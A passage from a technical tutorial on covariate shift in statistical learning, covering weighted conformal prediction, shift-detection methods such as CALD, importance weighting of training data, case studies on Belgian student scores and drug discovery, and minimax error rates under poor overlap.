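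Linear regression does give wider prediction intervals further from the data, but these intervals, like leverage, are reliable only if the regression has the right form. In the running example, X has mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, and the line fitted to 1,000 cases of Y = X² is flat at 1. At x = 4, its 95% prediction interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.8, while the true value is 16.

### Conformal prediction

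Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives intervals that do not depend on the model being right. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version, split conformal prediction. For intervals with 90% coverage, meaning that they contain the true outcome 90% of the time, it has four steps:

1. Train any model on part of the source sample.
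2. For each of n other source cases, the *calibration cases*, calculate the absolute difference between the outcome and the prediction. This is the case's score.
3. Find the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are in increasing order. With 99 calibration cases, it is the 90th smallest.
4. Add and subtract this score from the prediction for each new case.

The method requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If there are no ties, coverage is also at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1). A poor model makes the intervals wider but does not invalidate the guarantee.

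Covariate shift breaks exchangeability because the new case is more likely than the calibration cases to have certain covariates. For the flat line fitted to Y = X², 90% of source scores are below about 1.7, so the interval is 1 ± 1.7 for every case. This interval contains the outcome only when x lies between −1.64 and 1.64, which happens for 90% of source cases but only 36% of target cases when m = 2 and 9% when m = 3.

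### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the scores with the density ratio w. Suppose someone shows us all n + 1 cases in random order, without revealing which one comes from the target. Under exchangeability, each would be the new case with probability 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the probability for case i is instead

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

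where x is the new case's covariate value. The weighted method gives each calibration score this share of the total weight. The new case's own score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The interval then extends to the smallest score at which the scores up to that point hold at least 90% of the weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift, with weights that depend on the outcome instead of the covariates.

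Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression and another quarter for calibration. They created a shifted target by resampling the remaining half with probabilities that depended on two of the five covariates.

| Test cases and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary intervals | 90.2% |
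| Shift, ordinary intervals | 82.2% |
| Shift, weighted with the true w | 90.8% |
| Shift, weighted with an estimated w | 91.0% |

Estimating w with logistic regression and with a random forest gave 91.0% coverage in both cases, although the random forest intervals were sometimes much longer. This was a favourable test of estimated weights, because there were only five covariates and the logistic regression had exactly the right form.

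### When the interval becomes infinite

Weighting can produce infinite prediction intervals for cases that are rare in the source. A 90% interval is infinite when the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, because the calibration scores together then have less than the required 90%. This happens when w(x) is more than one ninth of the summed calibration weights. With 1,000 calibration cases, that sum is expected to be 1,000, so the limit for w(x) is about 111.

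In the running example, w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), which exceeds 111 when x > 3.36 for m = 2 and when x > 3.07 for m = 3. The table shows how much of the target lies beyond these points, and the half-width that an interval centred on the flat line needs to cover 90% of the target.

| Target mean m | Coverage of the unweighted interval, 1 ± 1.7 | Half-width needed for 90% coverage | Share of target with an infinite interval |
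|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.7 | 0% |
| 1 | 74% | 4.2 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 36% | 9.8 | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 17.3 | 47% |

At 95% coverage, the limit is one nineteenth of the summed weights, and the share with infinite intervals rises to 16% for m = 2 and 57% for m = 3. These figures use the expected sum of the weights. In a typical sample, the weights for m = 3 sum to only about 750, as the effective sample size calculation showed, and the share at 90% coverage is then 51%.

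An infinite interval is useless for a decision about one case, but it is a correct warning that the calibration data put no limit on the error. It also counts as covering the outcome, so if 47% of the intervals are infinite, the coverage guarantee would hold even if the finite ones contained only 81% of their outcomes.

In the Belgian example, with 1,000 Flemish students for calibration, the limit of 111 corresponds to an overlap score of about 0.013. Walloon students with lower scores would get infinite intervals, but a classifier can hardly estimate such low scores accurately. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when w is known. Like Tibshirani and colleagues, it assumes the source covers the target's support.

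Capping the density ratios can remove the infinite intervals, but it can also remove the coverage guarantee. For m = 3, with 1,000 calibration cases at evenly spaced percentiles and w capped at 50, every interval is finite, but the intervals contain only about 61% of the target outcomes because no calibration case is above x = 3.29.

### What 90% coverage leaves open

The coverage guarantee holds on average over the target, so failures can be concentrated among the least familiar cases. In the running example with m = 2 and unlimited calibration data, the weighted interval is 1 ± 9.8, which contains every outcome up to about x = 3.28 and none above it. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method guaranteeing 90% coverage at almost every covariate value, for every possible distribution, must have intervals of infinite expected length wherever the covariates are continuous.

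The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples an analyst might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even without a shift, about half of all large calibration samples give intervals with less than the intended coverage. Weighting usually makes coverage vary more from sample to sample. In the aerofoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues found that the coverage of weighted intervals varied about as much as that of unweighted intervals calibrated on only as many cases as the effective sample size.

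Pournaderi derives bounds on the shortfall for the one sample that an analyst has. For 90% coverage, the bounds depend mainly on the average density ratio w among the 10% of the target where w is largest. Dividing the number of calibration cases by this average gives their effective number. In the running example with m = 1, the average is about 10.6, so 1,000 calibration cases would count as about 95. This is far below the effective sample size of 368 for estimating an average, because the largest scores may belong to the cases with the largest weights. The calculation is only an illustration, since the theorem requires w to have a largest value and in this example it has none.

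An analyst can compensate by aiming for higher coverage. Suppose w never exceeds 4 and the analyst wants at least 95% coverage for 95% of calibration samples. One of Pournaderi's bounds requires about 1,100 calibration cases to achieve this without making the intervals automatically infinite. A simpler bound requires 9,600.

Errors in the estimated weights can reduce coverage further. A bound by Lei and Candès limits the loss to half the absolute difference between the true and estimated density ratios, averaged over the source. If an analyst estimated m as 1.8 instead of 2, the bound would be 0.08, so coverage would be at least 82%. Without target outcomes, the analyst cannot calculate this bound, since it requires the true w.

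### When the outcomes shift too

Covariate weights do not correct conditional shift. Choi (2026) studies covariate and conditional shift together in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*. In the simulation, outcomes cluster around one negative and one positive value. One covariate, U, determines how noisy the outcomes are, and another, V, helps predict their sign. In the most shifted target, outcomes are noisier, and 75% of them are positive instead of 22%.

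Choi assumes that the joint density ratio of covariates and outcome is proportional to

exp(aU + b × sign(Y))

Each choice of a and b implies a distribution of covariates in the target, so one can choose the pair whose implied distribution best matches the actual one. For example, if values of V that go with positive outcomes in the source are more common in the target, the method estimates that positive outcomes are more common there.

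For intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes, the corrected method covered 90.0% to 90.4% across six combinations of shifts. For the most shifted target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 75.5%, and weighting by the covariates alone covered 81.5%. The corrected prediction sets were longer, averaging 2.19 in total length against 1.49 for ordinary conformal prediction. Also adjusting the model's predictions for the estimated shift reduced the average to 1.53, with 89.9% coverage.

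This success depends on the assumed form of the shift and on how well V predicts the sign. The corrected coverage fell to 0.819 when Choi made V a weak predictor and to 0.727 when V carried no information. With the true density ratio, coverage stayed near 0.90, so the loss came from estimating the shift.

A more basic problem arises if the change in the outcomes can also depend on V. Choi proves that two different shifts can then produce the same target covariates. Wherever the chance of a positive outcome is 70% under one shift, it is 30% under the other, and no amount of source data or target covariates can distinguish them. On data about crime in US communities, every method trained on the other three regions covered less than 90% of the outcomes in the South.

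### Harmful and harmless shifts

Someone monitoring a model in daily use may first want to know whether the latest batch of cases differs enough to make its predictions less accurate. A shift is *harmful* if accuracy falls and *benign* if it stays about the same or rises. For yes-or-no errors, the covariance formula from earlier becomes

accuracy lost = E_source[(w(X) − 1) × error]

where the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Only the cases that the model gets wrong contribute. Nguyen and colleagues, who derive a version of this formula, point out that two equally large shifts can therefore have opposite effects. One may bring in more cases of the kinds that the model gets wrong, and the other fewer.

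A two-sample test, such as one based on the maximum mean discrepancy or on a classifier that separates the samples, responds to any difference in the covariates, even a trivial one if the samples are large enough. With 10,000 source and 10,000 target cases, a shift of m = 0.1 is about seven standard errors, but it raises the flat line's mean squared error only from 2 to 2.04. The test would also flag the earlier target with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, where the flat line is more accurate than on the source.

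This is common in real data too. Nguyen and colleagues used 1994 US census data to test predictions of whether someone has a high income, with men as the source and women as the target. TabPFN, the prior-fitted network described earlier, was right for 82% of the men and 91% of the women, but 12 of 15 existing detection methods still raised an alarm on practically every batch of women.

### Alarms based on disagreement

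Another group of methods tests how easily models that fit the source data can disagree on new cases. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, trains a small ensemble of models to disagree with the original model on the new batch while still predicting source cases correctly. This is usually easier when the new cases are unfamiliar, because the source data constrain predictions less there. A high rate of disagreement therefore triggers the alarm.

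Detectron starts from a model trained for one task and changes its weights. That is impractical for prior-fitted networks, which use the same weights for every task, so Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) for them. It changes only the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into predictions. In their experiments, it works as follows:

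1. Give the network 1,024 source cases as context, and set aside another 128 with known outcomes as the *anchor*.
2. Draw a batch of 128 further source cases and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Train the decoder for 50 steps with two aims: to predict the anchor outcomes correctly, and to give low probability to its own recorded predictions for the batch.
4. Record the remaining error on the anchor, called the *anchor loss*, and reset the decoder.
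5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 anchor losses from source batches.
6. Do the same with the new batch, whose outcomes are unknown. Raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the 50 source values.

It may seem surprising that a low loss triggers the alarm. If the new batch resembles the anchor, the two aims conflict, because contradicting the predictions for the batch also spoils similar predictions for the anchor. If the batch is unfamiliar, the decoder can change those predictions with little effect on the anchor. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss, that is, the directions in which each increases fastest. A training step of size η changes the anchor loss by about

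−η (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_b)

When the aims conflict, the second term is negative, so the anchor loss falls more slowly or even rises.

### What the theory of CALD guarantees

The bound on false alarms uses the same argument as conformal prediction. If the new batch comes from the source population, its anchor loss is exchangeable with the K source values. With the threshold at the α quantile, the probability of a false alarm is at most

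α + 1/(K + 1)

For α = 0.05 and K = 50, the bound is about 7%. It applies only when there is no shift, so it does not limit false alarms on benign shifts. It also requires the analyst to fix the settings in advance, but Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset partly by using known target batches, so the bound does not cover their main results. They report that a single fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average, with false-alarm rates close to the bound when there was no shift.

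They also prove that a shifted batch has a lower expected anchor loss than a source batch, but only if the shift is severe enough. This condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. They instead measured the conflict between the two aims directly and found it weaker for target batches on nine of the ten. This supports their explanation of how CALD works, but it does not guarantee that CALD will detect moderate shifts.

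### How well does CALD separate harm from novelty?

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL, on 14 datasets and compared it with 15 other methods. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a margin that allows for sampling error. Seven shifts were harmful, the largest in a dataset of forest types, where accuracy fell from 90% at elevations of 2,000 to 2,500 metres to 7% above 3,000 metres.

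The table shows their average results over the seven harmful and the seven benign datasets, for CALD and five of the other methods. Each method's threshold allows false alarms on about 5% of source batches.

| Method | Harmful batches with an alarm | Benign batches without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 95% | 45% |
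| GradOrth (match with the main directions of the source features) | 76% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Classifier separating the samples | 89% | 9% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination of detection and false alarm rates in the table, but its lead is modest. Simply monitoring the probability that the network gives to its predicted class detected harmful shifts just as often, with somewhat more false alarms. A model's confidence can thus help detect harmful shifts when an analyst compares it between batches, even if the probabilities are wrong. With TabPFN, CALD detected only 19% of the harmful batches of tissue images from a new hospital, compared with 100% with TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues suspect TabPFN's smaller decoder is the reason.

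Some of CALD's best results on benign shifts also need a qualification. Both networks avoided all false alarms on the census data. TabPFN avoided almost all of them on another income dataset, and TabICL did the same on photographs of faces. In all four cases, the researchers used the smallest learning rate because none of the larger ones gave stable results. At that rate the anchor loss mostly rose, and CALD raises an alarm only when it falls. On the census data, the losses for men and women were completely separate, so the lack of alarms does not mean that CALD measured little difference between the two groups.

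The false-alarm figures also depend on where the line between harmful and benign shifts is drawn. On data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, accuracy fell by 4.4 points between the summer of 2008 and the months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Both versions of CALD almost always raised an alarm. These alarms count as false because the loss is below the 4.8-point threshold, but the bank might well want to know about it. The alarms on hospital readmissions are more clearly false, because TabPFN was 2 points more accurate on the target data, planned admissions, than on the source data, emergency admissions.

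In a simulation with two covariates, Nguyen and colleagues moved the cases parallel to the boundary between the classes, which does not affect accuracy. CALD rarely responded to a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but it responded to moves of 2.1 and 7.1. They consider responses to such harmless shifts unavoidable for any monitor that relies on the network's features, because those features change even when the shift affects only cases the model gets right.

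As a possible remedy, they propose a second signal that compares the average probability of the true outcomes in the anchor with that of the predicted classes in the new batch. Under certain assumptions, the difference estimates the loss of accuracy. One assumption is that the network's confidence on very unfamiliar cases matches how often it is right, which can't be checked without target outcomes. Conditional shift is outside CALD's scope, as it is for any check that does not use target outcomes.

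## When does reweighting the training data help?

When the checks described so far show that a model is unreliable for a new population, the usual way to try to improve its predictions is *importance weighting*. This method multiplies each source case's loss, such as its squared error, by the density ratio w(x), so that cases typical of the target have more influence on the fit.

As in the covariance formula, averaging w(x) times any quantity over the source gives its average over the target. For the loss ℓ(x, y) of a fixed model, the source density cancels:

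E_source[w(X) ℓ(X, Y)] = ∫∫ [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] ℓ(x, y) p(y | x) p_source(x) dy dx = E_target[ℓ(X, Y)]

This requires both positivity and the same distribution of Y given X in the two populations.

An analyst averages w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) over the n source cases and chooses the model with the lowest average. In least squares, giving a case a weight of 4 has the same effect on the coefficients as including it four times. For any fixed model, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss, but it can be very imprecise.

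### Less bias, more variance

In the running example with m = 2 and Y = X², a straight line fitted without weights has a target error of 34, as before. With the true weights and unlimited data, the fitted line is y = 4x − 3 and its target error is 2, the lowest possible for a straight line.

Now suppose that the true relation is a straight line plus noise of variance 1. Both fits approach the true line as the sample grows, so weighting has no bias to remove. It does add variance, which depends on the squared weights. In this example,

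w(x)² p_source(x) = exp(m²) × (normal density with mean 2m and variance 1)

The least-squares formula gives an excess error of (2 + m²)/n without weights and exp(m²)(2 + m²)/n with them. Weighting multiplies the excess error by exp(m²), the reciprocal of the expected effective share. For m = 2, this factor is 54.6, so the excess error rises from 6/n to about 328/n.

The figure of 328/n applies only to very large samples, because much of that error comes from source cases near x = 4, which smaller samples rarely contain. With 1,000 source cases at evenly spaced percentiles, the excess error is about 0.07 with weights and 0.006 without them. If the true relationship is x², the weighted line from the same cases has a target error of about 2.3, close to the ideal.

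In this sample, weighting lowers the target error even if the true relation is only slightly curved. If the relation is a straight line plus cx², weighting helps once c exceeds about 0.04, because the target is so far from the source mean that a small curvature causes a large error there.

Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, in very large samples, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods if the model is well-specified. The error bounds of Ge and colleagues, described earlier, extend this result to all methods, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Ge and colleagues also prove that if the model is misspecified, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases, provided that w has a largest value.

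They argue that weighting should not be the default, because modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. But their theorem also requires a sample large enough to determine the model's parameters, and a very expressive model may have too many for that.

### When a few cases dominate

The variance problem can be severe enough to make weighting fail altogether. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), trace it to the second moment of the weights, E_source[w²]. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the weighted average typically misses the target loss by at most about

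√(E_source[w²] / n)

This is one over the square root of the expected effective sample size. Cortes and colleagues prove that learning with weights can succeed even when w has no upper limit, as long as its second moment is finite. Their bound then shrinks more slowly as the sample grows, and halving it takes about six times as many cases instead of the usual four, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For two normal distributions, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10, both centred at zero. A few extreme cases largely determine the fit, even though the source lies in the middle of the target. The most extreme of n source cases is about √(2 log n) from the centre and has a weight of the order of n^0.99, while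 the expected sum of all n weights is n.

Another simulation used two covariates and a classifier limited to straight boundaries, with the source and target centred in partly different places. The weighted classifier learned quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases and varied widely between runs.

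### Capping and shrinking the weights

Analysts often limit the variance by capping the weights or raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. The fit ranges from unweighted at λ = 0 to fully weighted at λ = 1. In the running example, a line fitted to x² with weights w^λ has the same target error as an unweighted line when the target mean is (1 − λ)m instead of m. For m = 2 and λ = 0.5, that mean is 1 and the error is 7.

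The table compares several choices for m = 2. The last column assumes noise of variance 1 and a large sample.

| Weights | Truth x², straight-line fit: error with unlimited data | Truth a line, straight-line fit: excess error × n |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 6 |
| w^0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| w^0.5 | 7 | 19 |
| w^0.75 | 3.1 | 62 |
| w, capped at 10 | 4.0 | 24 |
| w | 2 | 328 |

Capping the weights at 10 affects only 1.6% of source cases but removes more than 90% of the excess error from full weighting. The cap also raises the error under misspecification from 2 to 4, which is still far below 34.

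Caps are not always this useful. In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues with a ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect caps to help less when the large weights are correct than when they result from estimation error. Averaging the weights within groups did better in their test. They sorted the cases by weight, divided them into groups and gave every case its group's average weight, using cross-validation to choose the number of groups. The classifier then learned faster than with the original weights.

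The best power depends on how wrong the model's form is, which the analyst does not know. Existing methods choose a single power, for example by weighted cross-validation. In their 2026 work on model averaging, Zhang and colleagues avoid this choice by fitting a regression for each of several powers, including 0 and 1, and averaging the coefficients. The shares in the average minimise a criterion with two terms:

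- the average squared difference, over the target covariates, between the combined predictions and those of the fully weighted fit
- a penalty for variance, which is usually smallest for the unweighted fit

The first term moves the average towards full weighting, because the fully weighted fit has almost no bias for the target in large samples. The second term moves it back if the weights make the estimates too variable.

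If the model is misspecified, the excess error approaches that of the best possible average as the samples grow. If the model is well-specified, the shares concentrate on powers near 0 when the penalty increases with the sample size, but a fixed penalty does not guarantee this. Both results require w to be bounded above and accurately estimated. The criterion uses the fully weighted fit as its reference, so it is likely to be unreliable when a few cases dominate that fit.

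### Unbounded weights that have to be estimated

Most theory assumes either that w has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly, but usually neither is true. Liu and colleagues drop both assumptions for a family of flexible regression methods. With the capped estimate of w described earlier, these methods learn at a nearly optimal rate if w raised to some power greater than two has a finite average over the source.

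However, their method needs many covariate records without outcomes from both populations, and the number of these records has to grow as a power of the number of source cases with outcomes. If that power were 2, for example, ten times as many source cases with outcomes would require a hundred times as many covariate records. A higher power extends the guarantee to a wider range of relations between X and Y.

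Xu and colleagues show that a flexible model can do without weights if large density ratios are rare enough. Their guarantee that w can be estimated accurately requires the same condition, so it applies only where a flexible model can do without weights. In their simulations, the unweighted fit sometimes outperformed fits with the true w.

An analyst estimating w is usually safer underestimating the differences between populations than exaggerating them. Suppose the analyst estimates the shift in the running example as 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2. For the x² relation, either mistake raises the limiting error of the weighted line from 2 to about 3.1. If the true relation is a line, however, the lower estimate reduces the excess error from 328/n to 62/n, while the higher one raises it to about 3,900/n.

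### Why flexible models gain least

Weighting helps a straight line fit x² because the line cannot match the curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits well. With a model that can match the whole curve, there is no such trade-off. In the running example, weighting would raise the quadratic fit's excess error from about 23/n to about 1,256/n.

Trees also gain little from reweighting, because source cases in the same leaf have similar covariates and therefore similar weights. For m = 2, the weights in a leaf from x = 1.9 to x = 2.1 differ by a factor of at most 1.5, so the leaf's weighted average outcome is almost the same as its unweighted average. Across the range from −3 to 3, the weights differ by a factor of about 163,000, which is why reweighting changes a fitted straight line so much.

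Weights can still affect which regions a flexible model fits in most detail, for example by making a tree split more finely in regions that are common in the target. Ge and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and penalises complexity. In that analysis, if w has an upper limit, the unweighted fit is optimal with a suitable penalty. If w has no upper limit but its second moment is finite, a fit with capped weights is optimal. A flexible model may therefore still benefit from weights when overlap is poor.

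### Weighting the Flemish students

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues tested weighting with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many small trees and average over many plausible versions of them. In their simulation, each source sample had 200 cases and each target sample had 150, with four covariates. They varied the overlap by drawing 100, 50 or none of the source cases from the target's covariate distribution, and generated 40 datasets for each setting.

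The weighted model had a lower average error than the unweighted model only in the third setting. In the first two, w cannot exceed 2 and 4 respectively, but the unweighted model already did well and weighting mainly added noise. In the third, one covariate has a standard deviation of 3 in the source and 9 in the target, so the second moment of w is infinite. Weighting still helped there, which suggests that a large second moment is not a sufficient reason to avoid weighting, because the unweighted model may do even worse.

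The result was different with real data. The researchers trained models on Flemish students' mathematics and reading scores, then compared the models' predictions for Walloon students with those students' actual scores. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) in points. The three weighted models differ in the covariates used to estimate the overlap scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
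| Flemish data, unweighted | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Flemish data, weights from ten covariates related to the outcome | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| Flemish data, weights from all but two covariates | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Flemish data, weights from all covariates | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| Walloon data | 43.4 | 47.6 |

The third model left out two covariates, school autonomy and the number of computers per student. They distinguish the regions well but are weak predictors of financial literacy, so including them makes the weights more extreme without removing much bias.

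Trimming the weights and estimating them from a few summary variables also helped, but no weighted version matched the unweighted model. For mathematics, the unweighted model's 95% intervals contained 91% of the Walloon scores, compared with 38% for the model that used untrimmed weights from all covariates. One likely reason is that weighted BART treats a case with a large weight as a very precise measurement, which can make the model overconfident.

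Even the unweighted model was about 8 points less accurate in mathematics than one trained on Walloon students. It also tended to overestimate scores. This suggests that Walloon students scored lower in mathematics than Flemish students with the same covariates. That would be conditional shift, which weights based on covariates cannot correct.

For financial literacy itself, predictions with and without weights were similar on average. The mean predicted score for Walloon students was 516.7 without weights and 517.9 with them, a small difference given that the OECD equates 40 points with about a year of schooling. Individual predictions differed more, especially at the extremes, where the lowest was 159 without weights and 58 with them.

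Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues interpret the small difference as a sign of limited covariate shift. It is better evidence that BART is insensitive to the weights, as one would expect of a flexible model even under a considerable shift. The agreement also does not show that either set of predictions is accurate. Both models learned from the same Flemish scores, so both would be wrong in the same way if the relationship between the covariates and financial literacy were different in Wallonia. Without Walloon outcomes, the only evidence for preferring the unweighted model is the results for mathematics and reading.

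### An early test in drug discovery

*Understanding covariate shift in model performance* (McGaughey, Walters and Goldman, 2016) reported a similarly disappointing result a decade earlier. Drug companies train models on molecules they have already tested, but chemists later move on to structurally different ones. The researchers used data from five of their company's laboratory tests, covering properties such as solubility and a form of heart toxicity. They trained models on the oldest 75% of the molecules and predicted the results for the rest.

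A classifier easily distinguished the older molecules from the newer ones, so the covariates had shifted. The researchers estimated w with a method that makes the weighted training data resemble the new molecules as closely as possible, then used the weights in a logistic regression. Weighting did not produce a statistically significant improvement in any of the five tests.

A repeat of the comparison used public data on molecules that inhibit the enzyme beta secretase. It split more than 7,000 measurements into two clusters of similar molecules, trained a model on one cluster and predicted the other. Accuracy was 82.95% with reweighting and 82.73% without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

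McGaughey and colleagues did not find out why their models gained little from weighting, but they ruled out the explanation that the weights were all nearly equal. Their regressions used detailed structural fingerprints of each molecule, which may have made the models flexible enough to need little correction. Or too few training molecules may have resembled the new ones. The study tested only one way of estimating the weights, so it is weak evidence about weighting in general.

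### Correcting an average instead of each prediction

Weights can be more useful when the aim is to estimate the average outcome in the target, such as the mean financial literacy of Walloon students. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic debiased machine learning for covariate shifts*, leave the fitted model unchanged and use weights only to correct its average prediction:

1. Fit a model to part of the source sample and average its predictions over the target cases.
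2. For the other source cases, calculate the residuals, that is, the outcomes minus the predictions.
3. Multiply each residual by the estimated w(x), take the average, and add it to the result of the first step.
4. Repeat with other parts of the source sample held out, and average the results.

Suppose that Y = X², m = 2 and the model is the flat line at 1. The average prediction is 1, but the true target average is 5. The weighted residuals have an expected average of 4, so adding their average to the average prediction gives an estimate with no bias. If every weight were 10% too large, the corrected estimate would be 5.4 on average. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predictions, so it disappears if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

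This correction has the same variance problem as weighted fitting. With 1,000 source cases, its standard deviation is about 4.2, slightly more than the bias it removes. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.4 would take about 110,000 cases. A better model would also help, because smaller residuals make the correction less variable. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that the weights have an upper limit, but the weights in this example have none.

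### Where there are no cases to reweight

Weights can only change the influence of cases already in the source sample. In principle, an analyst can use w to estimate a fitted model's target error from source outcomes. In the running example with Y = X², the flat line's true target error is 34 for m = 2 and 119 for m = 3. But with 1,000 source cases at evenly spaced percentiles and the exact weights, the estimates are only about 21 and 35. They are too low because the line's largest errors occur at values of x above 3.29, where this sample has no cases.

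If part of the target distribution lies outside the source's support, reweighting cannot correct the estimate of target error, even with unlimited source data. Suppose 30% of target cases have no possible counterpart in the source, and a model's yes-or-no predictions are wrong for 10% of the rest. The target error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

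## How much more data does poor overlap demand?

Source cases are often cheap to collect, so an analyst with poor overlap may hope to make up for it with a larger source sample. Minimax rates describe how quickly the error can fall as the sample grows, and how much poor overlap slows this down.

### What a minimax rate is

No method is best for every possible relation between X and Y. Always predicting 7, for example, is perfect if the true mean of Y is 7 everywhere. Statisticians therefore fix a class of relations, such as all bounded curves whose slope never exceeds some limit, and judge each method by its largest expected error over that class. Error here means the excess error in the target, which excludes the noise. The lowest achievable value of this worst-case error is the *minimax risk*, and the *minimax rate* is how fast it falls as the sample grows.

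For a well-specified regression, the rate is 1/n, so halving the error takes twice the data. For one predictor and a curve with limited slope, the rate without a shift is n^(−2/3). To see why, suppose a method predicts at x by averaging the outcomes of source cases within a distance h. The number of such cases is proportional to n p(x) h, where p is the source density, so the variance is of the order of 1/(n p(x) h). The curve can change by an amount proportional to h within the window, so the squared bias is of the order of h². The two are equal when h is (n p(x))^(−1/3), and the error at x is then about

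(n p(x))^(−2/3)

With d predictors, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2 + d)), where n is the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes 2.8 times the data with one predictor and 64 times the data with ten.

A flexible model's accuracy at x therefore depends on how many source cases lie near x, while a well-specified line uses all the source cases. By the trace formula, covariate shift usually multiplies the line's error by a constant and leaves the rate at 1/n. In the running example, that constant is 1.5 for m = 1, 3 for m = 2 and 5.5 for m = 3. Averaging the flexible model's formula over the target gives exp(m²) instead, which is about 2.7, 55 and 8,100 for the same values of m.

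Even these figures apply only to enormous samples. For m = 2, half of the average comes from x above 6, where only about one in a billion source cases falls.

### When the density ratio has an upper limit

The simplest way to express overlap is an upper limit B on the density ratio w. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, use such a limit to study kernel ridge regression, which chooses the curve f that minimises

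average squared error on the source + λ‖f‖²

Here ‖f‖ measures the curve's roughness, and λ sets the penalty for it. For a common type of kernel, the unweighted fit has a target error on the order of (B/n)^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a regression with D terms, the error is on the order of BD/n. Ma and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of populations no method can do better, again apart from a logarithmic factor.

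In both cases, n source cases are worth about as much as n/B target cases. For example, suppose the target is a subgroup that makes up 1/B of the source. Then w equals B inside the subgroup, and only n/B source cases belong to it. In the Belgian example, if no Walloon student could have an overlap score below 0.1, B would be about 13, and the 5,675 Flemish students would be worth at least about 440 Walloon students, ignoring constants. If the lowest possible score were 0.01, they might be worth only 40. A well-specified regression often loses much less, because its error depends on the actual shift rather than the worst shift B allows.

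The penalty λ also has to shrink as B grows. Ma and colleagues' upper bound on the squared bias is proportional to λB, so a penalty that works well for the source can smooth away too much detail in the target. For the kernel above, the best λ is proportional to B^(−1/3), so when B is 8 it is half its value without a shift. Cross-validation on the source would tend to select the larger value, because it measures the error without a shift.

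Another way to control roughness is to set a fixed limit on ‖f‖ and choose the best-fitting curve within it. Without a shift, this works as well as a penalty, even if the limit is exactly the roughness of the true curve, but under covariate shift it can fail. Ma and colleagues construct populations for which the error of the fixed-limit fit is at least of the order of B³/n². If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), this error never falls, while the error of the penalised fit falls as n^(−2/9). In their simulations, the penalised fits were rougher than the true curve, and increasingly so for larger B, so a limit set at the true curve's roughness would exclude them.

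For the fits with capped weights mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues obtain similar rates, with the second moment of w in place of B.

### Comparing probability in small balls

An upper limit on w is uninformative if w is infinite at even one point. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, instead compare the probabilities that the two populations assign to small balls around target points. Their *transfer exponent* is the smallest γ for which some positive constant C satisfies

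source probability of the ball ≥ C r^γ × target probability of the ball

for every radius r and practically every target point, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1.

The exponent is 0 if w has an upper limit. If the target is uniform between −1 and 1 and the source density is proportional to |x|^γ, w is infinite at 0, but the exponent is γ. If the source fills a D-dimensional region and the target lies on a d-dimensional surface inside it, the density ratio doesn't exist, but the exponent is D − d. The exponent is infinite if the target extends beyond the source's support, or if w grows faster than any power, as it does for two well-separated normal distributions.

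The theorem concerns classification from n source cases and n_T target cases with known outcomes. For one predictor, if the probability of each class changes with limited slope, the two samples together give the same rate as a target sample of size

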